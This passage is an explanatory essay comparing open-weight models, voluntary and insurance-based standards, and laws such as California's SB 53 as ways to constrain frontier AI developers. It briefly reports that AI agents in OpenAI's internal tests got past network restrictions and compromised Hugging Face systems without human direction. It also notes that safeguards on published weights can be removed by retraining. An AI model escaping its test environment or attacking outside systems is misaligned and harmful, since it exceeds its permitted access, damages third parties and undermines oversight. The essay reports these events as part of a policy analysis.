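# Open diffusion and voluntary standards versus state regulation in governing frontier AI

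## What is being compared and what counts as a constraint

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the few companies that build them. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions in law or chemistry. At the end of 2026 the frontier includes Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which were all released within ten days in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that two months earlier the heads of the largest companies had said publicly that the technology was improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. So there is some agreement that these companies need restraining, but people disagree about whether rivals who give comparable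 models away, rules the industry sets for itself, or law will do it soonest and most reliably.

### Models, standards and laws

A trained model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer arrives at them through expensive training. If the developer keeps the weights and gives access only through its own service or a partner's, the model is closed. Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter it. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is one. Most open-weight releases are less open than the older term "open source" implies, since developers often withhold the training data or the full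 code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*.

Open diffusion is the spread of AI capability to many users, firms and countries through published weights and research. How much it matters depends partly on the open-weight lag, which is how far behind the best closed models the best open-weight models are, in time, on a stated measure. Estimates vary widely depending on the measure. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. Hedlin reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that put the lag in cyber capabilities at 4 to 7 months.

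A voluntary standard is a rule of conduct that a company adopts, alone or with others, without being legally required to. The usual example is the safety framework, a document in which a developer describes how it plans to manage the risks of its more capable models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence survey by more than 100 independent experts. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 also counts, even though a president signed it, because it is voluntary, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

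Some voluntary standards are market-driven, meaning that customers, insurers, investors or business partners enforce them by withholding business. The lawyer Tam, in *United States*, advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations. A hospital that refused to sign a contract until the developer promised to report incidents would be enforcing such a standard. Tam is only giving advice, though, and a lost sale would be better evidence that these standards bind developers.

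State regulation consists of rules or orders that a government can enforce by penalty or prohibition. The US executive order of June 2026 does not meet this definition because it set up only a voluntary review of models before release. California's Senate Bill 53 does, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes it as the first enforceable US framework for the most advanced systems. The bill, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a large frontier developer as a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The bill also creates civil penalties for violations.

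The same framework can therefore be a voluntary standard in one place and a legal duty in another. Californian legislators added a penalty for breaking a practice that the major developers already followed, as noted in the bill's findings. The company still chooses much of the framework's content and may rewrite it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

A constraint is anything that makes a frontier developer or user act differently than it otherwise would have. By this test, on the day SB 53 took effect, it put little constraint on a company that already published and followed its framework, and more on a company that did neither. The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a company would otherwise have done. But without it, every published promise would count as a constraint, including promises to carry on as before.

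### Two meanings of fragmentation

Fragmentation can mean many competing suppliers of models or many differing sets of rules. People debating frontier AI often shift from one meaning to the other.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes a market with many suppliers. Because the weights of Chinese models are public, any company with servers can offer them to customers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialist firms, and competition among these hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes how the European Union, China, US states and dozens of other countries are building incompatible sets of rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and commitments. It finds that the EU's code of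 practice gives a developer two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, while California usually allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

Fragmentation among suppliers is different from fragmentation among rulebooks. Ten suppliers may all operate under one statute, for example, while a monopolist selling in fifty states may face fifty. The patchwork of state laws therefore adds no support to an argument, based on falling prices, that market fragmentation will hold the leading developers back. The two kinds can even work against each other. A company with a large legal department copes with fifty statutes more easily than a start-up does, so more rulebooks may leave fewer suppliers. More suppliers, meanwhile, give each regulator more firms to find, some of them abroad.

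### Five objects of constraint

A claim that something constrains frontier AI can refer to at least five objects:

1. the pace of development, meaning how fast the best models improve;
2. the release of a particular model;
3. misuse by others, such as fraud, cyberattacks or work on weapons;
4. accidents caused by the model itself;
5. the power of the leading companies over their customers, their competitors and the public.

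Pace can mean how fast AI reaches users (adoption) or how fast the best models improve (development). Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, drew this distinction in July 2026, according to cloudmagazin (2026). He thinks open-weight models help adoption about as much as closed ones but slow development, because investors will not pay for a lead that a free competitor soon erases. Whether or not he is right, his argument concerns development, and the frontier would not advance if everyone in a country suddenly started using last year's models.

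Limits on releasing a model also differ from limits on the pace of development. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three serious frontier AI bills were before the US Congress in early December 2026. All three would let the government block a dangerous model. Only one, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal body limit how fast a company's models gain in capability, or the inputs to their development. The difference matters because a company that may not sell a model can still use it to build the next one, unless a rule forbids that.

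The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes misuse from accidents, which it calls malicious use and malfunctions. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others. No human directed the individual steps. Vetting customers would not have prevented this, since no customers were involved, and a hold on public release would not have applied to the tests.

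Company power differs from the other four worries because a firm can dominate a market with a model that never harms anyone. Microsoft (2026) raised this worry in an open letter, arguing that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure, weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a handful of providers. The letter had 235 corporate signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Some signatories have a commercial interest in open models because they sell the chips and rent out the servers that customers use to run them. Closed developers have commercial interests too. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun, a competition campaigner, who thinks their safety concerns are often sincere but also sees their commercial position as vulnerable to cheaper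 rivals.

One mechanism can strengthen control over one object and weaken it over another, and published weights are the clearest case. Suppose an insurer runs its claims department on a closed model. The developer can raise the price, change the terms or withdraw the model. Once somebody publishes the weights of a model that does the job about as well, the insurer can run that model on machines of its choosing, and the developer loses most of its leverage. Now suppose a criminal wants help with break-ins. A closed developer can monitor account creation, payments and query patterns, and it can shut the criminal's account. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, lists these signals as reasons why companies that sell access are well placed to detect abuse. A criminal who has downloaded the weights needs no account, can remove the built-in safeguards by further training at little cost,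 and has a copy that nobody can recall. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats the risks of released weights as irreversible and international.

Open release removes the ability to stop a given user, though total harm from misuse might still fall. Microsoft argues in its letter that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open which side gains more from AI. A closed developer can keep the ability to stop users by restricting access. In November 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to customers it had approved, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That makes misuse harder, but it also lets OpenAI decide which companies may defend themselves with the model.

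### Four yardsticks

Response lag is the time between a new capability or incident and the first action that changes what a developer does. Passing a law or filing a report does not by itself end the lag. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the developer can report on time without changing its conduct. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. If the British estimate of the open-weight lag in cyber is right, a cyber capability that only closed models had when the bill passed would appear in open-weight models well before those measures took effect.

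Coverage is the share of relevant developers, models and uses that a constraint reaches. Small differences in a definition can change it substantially. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵, so they would reach about six times as many models. These figures are outside estimates and predate the autumn's releases, so the ratio is more informative than the counts. Voluntary schemes also have gaps in coverage. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that US open-weight models are exempt from the federal government's voluntary review of frontier models. Özcan and colleagues observe that if one company judges a model too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one after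 minimal evaluation.

A constraint is strong if it changes behaviour even when the change is burdensome, so easy compliance tells us little about strength. Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, says that developers earn their return on a frontier model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts. A rule that delays a release by a month is therefore a better test of strength than one that requires a web page. The size of a penalty can also mislead. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, judged that a company could easily afford a proposed kill-switch rule's fines of around $20 million a day if its alternative was to stop serving its model. He put more weight on a court order to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues apply a similar standard to promises, treating a power to halt a system as only a claim if nobody has ever used or tested that power.

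A constraint is durable if it outlasts a change of incentives. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer weakens its safety standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow, which makes voluntary standards look fragile. But government rules can also be withdrawn. President Biden's 2023 executive order imposed reporting requirements on developers of advanced AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Published weights are partly durable. Nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have copied, so the competition it provides continues even if the developer changes its mind. However, the model becomes outdated, and the developer can keep the next one closed.

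### The main positions

One camp expects open diffusion and a market with many suppliers to constrain the leading companies first, because a cheap rival limits what they can charge without needing anyone's permission. Supporters of voluntary and market-driven standards expect companies, auditors and customers to act sooner than a legislature can. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, accordingly welcomes the September accord as in many ways a positive step, though with questions left open. Supporters of binding law answer that only a penalty can constrain a company that does not want to be bound. A fourth group doubts that state control will come in time or reach far enough. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), for instance, argues that closing access to open weights, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

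Many people combine these views, or share a prediction and disagree about whether to welcome it. Ball thinks open weights slow the frontier and counts that against them. Stout disputes the prediction and wants open models to compete freely and closed developers to tighten their own security. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a laboratory first publish who in the company can stop a system, then give an outsider the power to stop it by contract, and finally have the arrangement secured by law. The Manhattan Institute would have the state offer developers an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. In return, developers would release open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

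## The case that open models and fragmentation restrain the leading developers

People who expect open models and a crowded market to restrain the leading AI companies make three arguments, often without distinguishing them. The economic argument is that free models of nearly the same quality reduce the profits that pay for the next frontier model. The dispersal argument is that many holders of a capability can check any one company or state. The exit argument is that customers and countries able to run their own models can refuse terms set by a supplier or a government. Each argument depends on different facts, so one can be wrong even if the others are right. All three concern fragmentation among suppliers, not among sets of rules.

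### Free models and the cost of the next one

Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of the outcome, gave the clearest statement of the economic argument in a post on X about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, a day after the model was announced. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quoted his warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Stout quotes the same post's claim that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist".

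Ball had started at OpenAI eleven days earlier. He writes in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that his team shapes the company's policy on frontier AI, including its proposals for legislation. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so he had an obvious interest in the subject. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Tim Sweeney, head of the games company Epic, compared him to a taco corporation warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. But Ball was not speaking for his employer, which later signed Microsoft's letter in defence of open weights. He addressed his remark to "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible and who, he thought, were cheering for something that would slow it down. In June, after accepting the job but before starting it, he had also described the short window in which developers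 earn their money.

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, which the developer must earn back by charging more than the model costs to run.
2. The developer can charge that much only until somebody offers a comparable model for less.
3. Open-weight developers keep publishing comparable models within months.
4. Early competition leaves the developer with less profit to reinvest, and it makes investors less willing to fund the next training run.
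5. The frontier moves as fast as it does because of that investment.

Open-weight models therefore slow frontier AI development. Ball writes that they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on chips and data centres. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, drew the distinction between lost profits and reluctant investors. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he writes that Ball is right about the mechanism.

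A few months can determine whether a developer recovers the cost of training a model. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on training and then earns $500 million a month above running costs until a free equivalent appears. It breaks even after eight months. If the equivalent arrives after nine months, the developer has recovered its money and has something to show investors. If it arrives after four, the developer is still $2 billion short and must recover the rest at lower prices. Lambert thinks Kimi K3 cut the open-weight lag from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts it at four months or more, with a median guess of six. This hypothetical developer would roughly break even on the older estimate and fall well short on Lambert's new one.

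Stout, of the International Center for Law & Economics, objects that Ball cannot hold both that the frontier stays valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it. In his view, free substitutes pose little threat if customers keep paying for frontier capabilities. If customers switch, Stout calls that competition, since they have decided that the frontier isn't worth the extra price.

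Ball can avoid this dilemma by distinguishing a model's value to its users from the amount its developer can collect. A medicine is worth as much to patients the day after its patent expires, but its inventor earns much less. Ball can therefore consistently hold that frontier models are valuable and that developers now have too little time to profit from them. The objection is stronger against his prediction about communism. Ball thinks that in a world dominated by open weights, the state will probably end up providing AI as public infrastructure. That would require private investment in the frontier to stop almost completely, and Stout is right that it won't while some customers will pay to have the best model early. Lambert also predicts a much less drastic outcome than Ball does, since he expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the world's most valuable companies.

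Stout also cites Linux as a precedent. This free operating system copied many functions of Windows and macOS, and it became the basis for Android and much of the cloud-computing business. Companies gave it away or helped build it because they made their money on products that ran on top of it. A chipmaker or cloud provider might fund open models for the same reason, without state involvement. Thezvi grants the comparison but presumes that such funding would not make financial sense at current levels of AI spending. Writing an operating system costs much less than training a series of frontier models, so the precedent shows that private firms will pay for a free product, but not whether they would pay this much.

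Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, has a different reason for thinking that the leading companies will be fine. He points out in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that downloading weights saves the cost of research but not the cost of running the model for each customer. He imagines three suppliers of a commodity, each able to produce ten units, at costs of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. If customers want 25 units at $20, all three charge about $20, so the first earns $10 a unit, the second $5 and the third nothing. Thompson thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably have among the lowest costs for a given quality of answer, partly because their models need fewer steps to reach it. If so, open competitors would lower prices but still leave them a profit. That profit will pay for the next model only if sales grow faster than training costs. Thompson expects that they will, in which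 case the economic argument fails.

According to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, makes the related point that cheaper AI leads people to use more of it, so total spending need not fall. This answers Ball's sentence about capital spending better than his claim about the frontier, because a data centre full of customers running Kimi K3 counts as AI investment even though its owner may not have trained any models.

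Open models may also speed up the frontier, since everyone can build on what others publish. Thezvi believes this effect was historically important and that it certainly helps followers catch up. He suspects that if the law required all frontier models to be open, a far more extreme case than the present one, the lost revenue would slow progress more than the sharing would speed it up.

The economic argument also depends on somebody continuing to pay for models and give them away. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Scientific American that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions, and that publishing the weights lets it benefit from computing capacity that other companies have built. Thompson sees a national strategy, in which cheap AI raises the value of the robots and other physical goods that China makes. Ball thinks Chinese developers publish partly out of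 ideology and partly because few people would pay for a second-best model from China. If he is right, a Chinese developer that took the lead would have less reason to publish. Alibaba stopped releasing the weights of its leading models earlier in 2026 and changed course again in July, according to Stratechery. So this constraint will last only as long as a few companies, and perhaps one government, keep to their current strategy.

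Competition from open models could slow the pace of development but also make individual releases hastier, a side effect that none of these writers dwells on. A developer with four months to earn its money back has a stronger reason to skip a month of safety testing than one with a year.

### Many holders as a check on each

The dispersal argument is older and doesn't depend on anyone's profits. Its proponents argue that advanced AI gives power to whoever controls it, and that nobody can rely on a controller to restrain itself, however good its intentions. They say that parties with comparable capability can expose one another's mistakes, compete for one another's customers and defend themselves, so the more such parties there are, the less any one company or state can do unopposed.

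Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early version of this case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which opposed proposals to license the development of powerful models. He argued that if AI became as powerful as the proposers feared, licensing would give that power to a few companies and whoever controlled them. People with the whole model could do far more with it than people who used it through a restricted service, so the imbalance might be worse than the danger that licensing was meant to prevent. Howard preferred to regulate harmful uses and let society have the tools to defend itself.

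Konwinski makes a more recent version of the argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He co-founded Databricks, a data company that Chan expects to offer Kimi K3 to its customers, so he too has a related commercial interest. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of companies now decide, in the name of safety, who may work at the frontier and on what, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski thinks the company's real mistake was assuming it had the right to make that decision.

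The episode is a good example of the power he worries about but a weaker one of his remedy. Anthropic changed course after public criticism, and the critics did not need their own frontier model to object. They might have had less influence without a rival to turn to, but the episode doesn't establish that.

Konwinski proposes a research commons rather than openness at all costs. Universities and other independent researchers would share computing power and access to advanced models, supported by public and philanthropic money and help from companies. He compares it to the early internet, where engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee built systems that anyone could join without permission. He also argues that safety comes from error correction, as in aviation and medicine, and that outsiders can find errors only in systems they can study.

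Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar policy from a less alarmed view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and ask which policies would still be sensible if that forecast proved wrong. They compare nonproliferation, which confines powerful AI to a few trusted holders, with resilience, which improves society's ability to absorb harm from any source. They argue that nonproliferation is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one of the few permitted models affects everyone who relies on it. Resilience relies on many decision-makers and defenders, and on competition between models, including open ones. Their aim is to limit damage when something goes wrong, and they don't predict that dispersal will make OpenAI or Anthropic slow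 down.

The main objection is that spreading models across many organisations restrains companies but does not restrict how the models are used. If a hundred organisations hold a model, none of them can dominate the others with it, but any of them can use it against a third party. Thezvi argues that a bill cannot both let anyone publish any model they like, whatever the government decides, and deal with catastrophic risks. Rules that exempt open models would bind the closed laboratories, but people could still use open models for the same dangerous purposes.

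How serious this is depends on the threat. A company with a good model can search its own software for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. Stout therefore wants defensive tools to spread as widely as the attacks, and he notes that DARPA, the US military research agency, published the automated security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. A local model helps a city much less against an engineered virus, because defence needs vaccines and hospitals. The case for dispersal is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, and a claim that it makes everyone safer has to cover both.

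A second difficulty is that publishing a model's weights gives its capability only to those who can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Chizhik points out that a model of that size needs a cluster of specialised processors and a team that knows how to operate it. In practice, this limits it to cloud companies, large firms, governments and well-funded laboratories, which outnumber the few closed developers but are far fewer than "anyone". Producing a new frontier model is harder still, which is why Konwinski asks for public investment. His proposal comes close to a future that Ball dreads. Ball says that while he was in government, lobbyists asked him to support a federal data centre, costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so that start-ups could train models at a subsidy and give them away. If one government funded all of these models, it could decide what was trained,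 however many people held the weights.

Publishing a model's weights makes it harder for one state to monopolise the capability, but it also makes it easier for every state to use it. In an interview with Ball for Interconnects, the interviewer raised the worry that the US Department of War could take an open model and use it for any purpose. A company with a closed model can refuse to serve a government, though the government may punish it for refusing, but it loses that option once it publishes the weights.

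### The ability to leave

An open model can give customers an alternative even if it is less capable than frontier models. An insurer that can move its claims department to an open model no longer depends on its supplier's terms or on the laws of the supplier's country. Suppliers have to treat customers better when those customers can leave, so open models limit what suppliers and their governments can demand, even if few customers switch.

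In July 2026, Hugging Face's security team used an open-weight model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The team first tried leading American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It then ran GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 logs. According to the account that Stratechery quotes, Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident, to avoid being locked out and to keep sensitive data in-house.

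This is stronger evidence than a hypothetical customer threatening to leave, because the supplier's terms obstructed a real customer, which got around them. The evidence is limited, though, because Hugging Face is in the business of hosting models and could set one up in a crisis, which a hospital probably could not. Moving to an open model also lets a customer avoid a supplier's sensible terms along with the rest. The safeguards in this case existed to stop attackers, and an attacker can run GLM 5.2 too.

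For countries, another government may set the terms. In June 2026 an American export order led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 for all its customers (Page, 2026, *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*). A foreign ministry that relied on the model could do nothing about that, whereas one running published weights would have been unaffected. When Interconnects asked Ball whether growing state control would help or hurt open models, he guessed that in the long run it would be "profoundly good" for them.

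Leaving one supplier may mean depending on another. Thompson welcomes open weights but thinks it is a problem that American defenders have to rely on Chinese ones. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that users of a model whose training they cannot examine "might not know what's in there". Users also need chips, which a foreign government may control. And because a downloaded model becomes outdated, they will need somebody to publish a better one. The exit argument is therefore strongest for tasks where last year's model is good enough.

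A government can also make it harder to switch to open models without banning them. Ball predicted that the Trump administration would direct agencies to create doubt about Chinese models, for example through a Federal Reserve bulletin warning that they may contain backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access). Regulated companies such as banks would then avoid the models, whether or not the warning was well founded, while start-ups could still use them. Interconnects cites a report that the White House had considered going further, by letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

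Ball's prediction caused more anger than the economics. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called the use of regulatory uncertainty as a weapon "completely unacceptable", according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Ball replied that he was making a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supports open models until AI becomes too dangerous. Thezvi thinks Sacks misread Ball. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* observes that it is hard to find anyone who openly leads a campaign against open weights, although Anthropic was notably absent from the companies that signed Microsoft's letter.

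### Whether a slower frontier would be better

Ball and Lambert agree that open models slow investment at the frontier, but they disagree about whether this is good. Lambert calls it a net good for society because it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities and lets more of them influence what happens. That wider influence matters because any single company is likely to have trouble controlling such an important technology safely. Cheaper models also help ordinary businesses, which take years to adapt AI to their work and lose little if the frontier advances more slowly.

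However, Lambert adds the condition that the best models should stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear, so that people can prepare for what the new models make possible. A longer lag gives defenders more time, but it also weakens the pressure on the leading companies by giving them longer to earn the profits that pay for the next model. The outcome Lambert prefers needs a lag somewhere in between, and nobody is in a position to set it.

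The word "decelerationist" oversimplifies Ball's view. In September 2026, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), he called for an end to the AI "race". He wrote that human experts had lost, or would soon lose, the ability to guarantee that frontier systems would not do dangerous and unpredictable things. He thought it would be madness to race towards that, and wanted governments to cooperate on monitoring the systems and making them safer. He therefore does not object to slowing down as such. His complaint in July seems to have been about the means, because open weights would slow the frontier by removing its funding, which leaves nobody in charge of the pace, and would spread models that he regards as effectively ungovernable.

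Others question what "slower" should refer to. Neil Chilson, a critic whom Chizhik quotes, also counts the use of AI to solve real problems as progress, and by that measure open models speed progress up. Ball conceded this for the short term but kept his view of the long term. Stout argues that if customers prefer a cheaper model to a better one, less investment in better models is simply what they chose. Customers' choices are a reasonable test of whether a product is worth its price, but they are a poor guide to how fast the frontier should move because they leave out the benefits and dangers to everyone else.

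The value of slowing down also depends on how people use the time. Lambert says that even nine months is very little time to prepare for a capability that will eventually be available to everyone. He wants a crash programme to enable governments and other independent bodies to test models themselves, so that they don't have to take the word of companies with money at stake.

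## The case for voluntary and market-driven standards

Competition from open models reduces what the leading developers earn, but it can't be aimed at a particular danger the way a standard can. A standard might require a developer to test how well a model breaks into computers before releasing it, or to guard unreleased weights against theft. When no law requires compliance, a developer follows the standard because others would otherwise withhold something it wants, such as a contract, an insurance policy or a clean audit report. Supporters plausibly argue that this approach is faster than legislation and that the people writing the rules know the technology better. But the organizations that impose these conditions mostly protect themselves, which leaves some of the largest risks uncovered.

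### Safety frameworks and contracts

A company's own safety framework binds it, if at all, through its staff. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) lists what a framework should contain: risk levels with matching safeguards, protection for unreleased weights, a plan for critical incidents, and internal oversight. Suppose a framework forbids releasing any model that can give expert help with a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place, and a test finds that a model has this ability. The safety team can refuse to approve the release. A manager who wants to go ahead must then override a written rule in front of colleagues, who may resign or talk to the press.

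A framework can also apply to a model that is still in training. The company can revise the framework quickly, which helps it respond to new dangers but also makes a promise easy to drop once it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with a pledge to pause development. Companies are most likely to give too little weight to risks that would harm outsiders without damaging the company's reputation.

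Customers have a different kind of leverage because they can refuse to buy. A bank or a government department can write a new safety term into its next contract within weeks, though an existing contract usually runs until renewal. These terms will cover the buyer's own risks, such as losing data or service. A hospital has little reason to pay extra for a guarantee that the same model won't help a stranger make a pathogen. Some buyers even want weaker safeguards, as Hugging Face's investigators did after the July break-in. Someone who downloads a model's weights may have no contract with the developer beyond a licence.

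### Insurance

Before selling a policy to an AI developer, an insurer can ask how the developer tests its models and who has the power to shut one down. It can then refuse coverage, or set a premium that is lower for better answers. Business policies commonly run for a year, so the insurer can revise its terms at each renewal. It also loses money if it misjudges the risk, so it has good reason to find out which precautions work.

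This incentive weakens when a loss exceeds what the insurer and the developer can pay together. Suppose a hypothetical developer has $19 billion in assets and a liability policy that pays up to $1 billion. A precaution costing $30 million a year would halve the chance of an accident. The example assumes that courts would hold the developer liable for all the harm. The table compares a fairly common accident with a rare catastrophe.

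| Invented figures | Common accident | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if it happens | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Yearly chance without the precaution | 20% | 0.2% |
| Yearly chance with the precaution | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected harm avoided each year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Part that the insurer would have paid | $100 million | $1 million |
| Part that the developer would have paid | nothing | $19 million |
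| Part that the victims would have borne | nothing | $80 million |

The precaution prevents the same expected harm in both cases, worth more than three times its cost. With the common accident, the insurer expects to save $100 million a year and can lower the premium by up to that amount, so the developer has a financial reason to spend the $30 million. With the catastrophe, the insurer pays up to its $1 billion limit, the developer loses its $19 billion and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $80 billion. The insurer and developer together expect to save only $20 million a year from the precaution, which is less than it costs, so a developer that considers only its own finances will skip it.

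Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A larger catastrophe doesn't strengthen the incentive, since a loss of $1 trillion would cost this developer the same $19 billion. A higher insurance limit would help, but an insurer would have to be willing to sell it. The example also makes insurance look more effective than it would be, because it assumes that the probabilities are known, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate them.

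Insurers can also withdraw through an exclusion, a clause that removes a type of claim from a policy. In January 2026, optional exclusions for generative AI took effect in the standard policy wording that Verisk, a data company, supplies to American insurers. A developer without cover still has its own assets at stake, but its insurer no longer has a reason to inspect its models. Customers may then put pressure on the developer instead, because a business whose own policy excludes AI claims is more likely to demand that the developer compensate it for losses.

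### Certificates and audits

A certificate lets a buyer rely on somebody else's inspection. The main international certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. The standard covers how an organisation manages its AI systems, including who is responsible for them and how it assesses risks and corrects mistakes. Certifiers can refuse or withdraw the certificate, and customers can make it a condition of purchase. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. ISO typically reviews its standards every five years, and a developer may replace its best model many times in that period.

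ISO/IEC 42001 also concerns the organisation more than any particular model. A company can hold its risk meetings on schedule, keep proper records and still build an agent that breaks out of its test environment.

An external auditor can examine more closely whether a developer's controls work, and can withhold a favourable report. Google proposes yearly audits, which would at first check only whether a developer had followed its own framework. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor completed the report, which would then go confidentially to an oversight body. Google wants to protect trade secrets and security findings, and a list of unfixed weaknesses would help an attacker. But if customers and insurers never see the report, they can't refuse business because of what it found. Publishing the auditor's overall verdict while keeping the details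 confidential would largely solve this problem.

A developer may release several models between yearly audits. Google proposes that the developer declare, before releasing each materially new frontier model, that it has followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. This still relies on the developer's word, though a false declaration about a particular model is easier to prove than a breach of a general promise to be careful. Another weakness of audits, which financial audits share, is that an auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason not to upset it.

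### Industry bodies

An industry body can withhold membership, but this matters only if companies need to be members. The Frontier Model Forum, which four leading AI companies founded in 2023, develops guidelines, but a company that left could keep selling its models. By contrast, American brokers fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for them. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot keep dealing with the public, because securities law requires most brokers to belong.

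Google wants something similar for the most advanced models. Its proposed frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO, would be an industry-funded body under a federal agency, with every frontier model developer as a member. The board would combine independent directors with industry representatives. Google's best argument is that a FARO could pay market salaries, which government agencies struggle to match, and that its employees could hold the security clearances needed to discuss classified threats. It could also replace technical definitions without waiting for a legislature. Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, then move to a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

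Google's precedents include FINRA, state bar associations and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets rules for the power grid. It also lists the American Medical Association, which is a poor fit because state boards license doctors. The strongest precedents work because the law makes their rules hard to avoid. Google seems to want similar legal backing eventually. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, calls the audits voluntary, but the white paper says developers could later have to submit their models to substantive audits.

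Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published a plan on 14 July 2026 that puts more weight on testing the models themselves. He heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His standards body would work like this:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks, and any model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed.
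2. Developers voluntarily share such a model for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get past safeguards.
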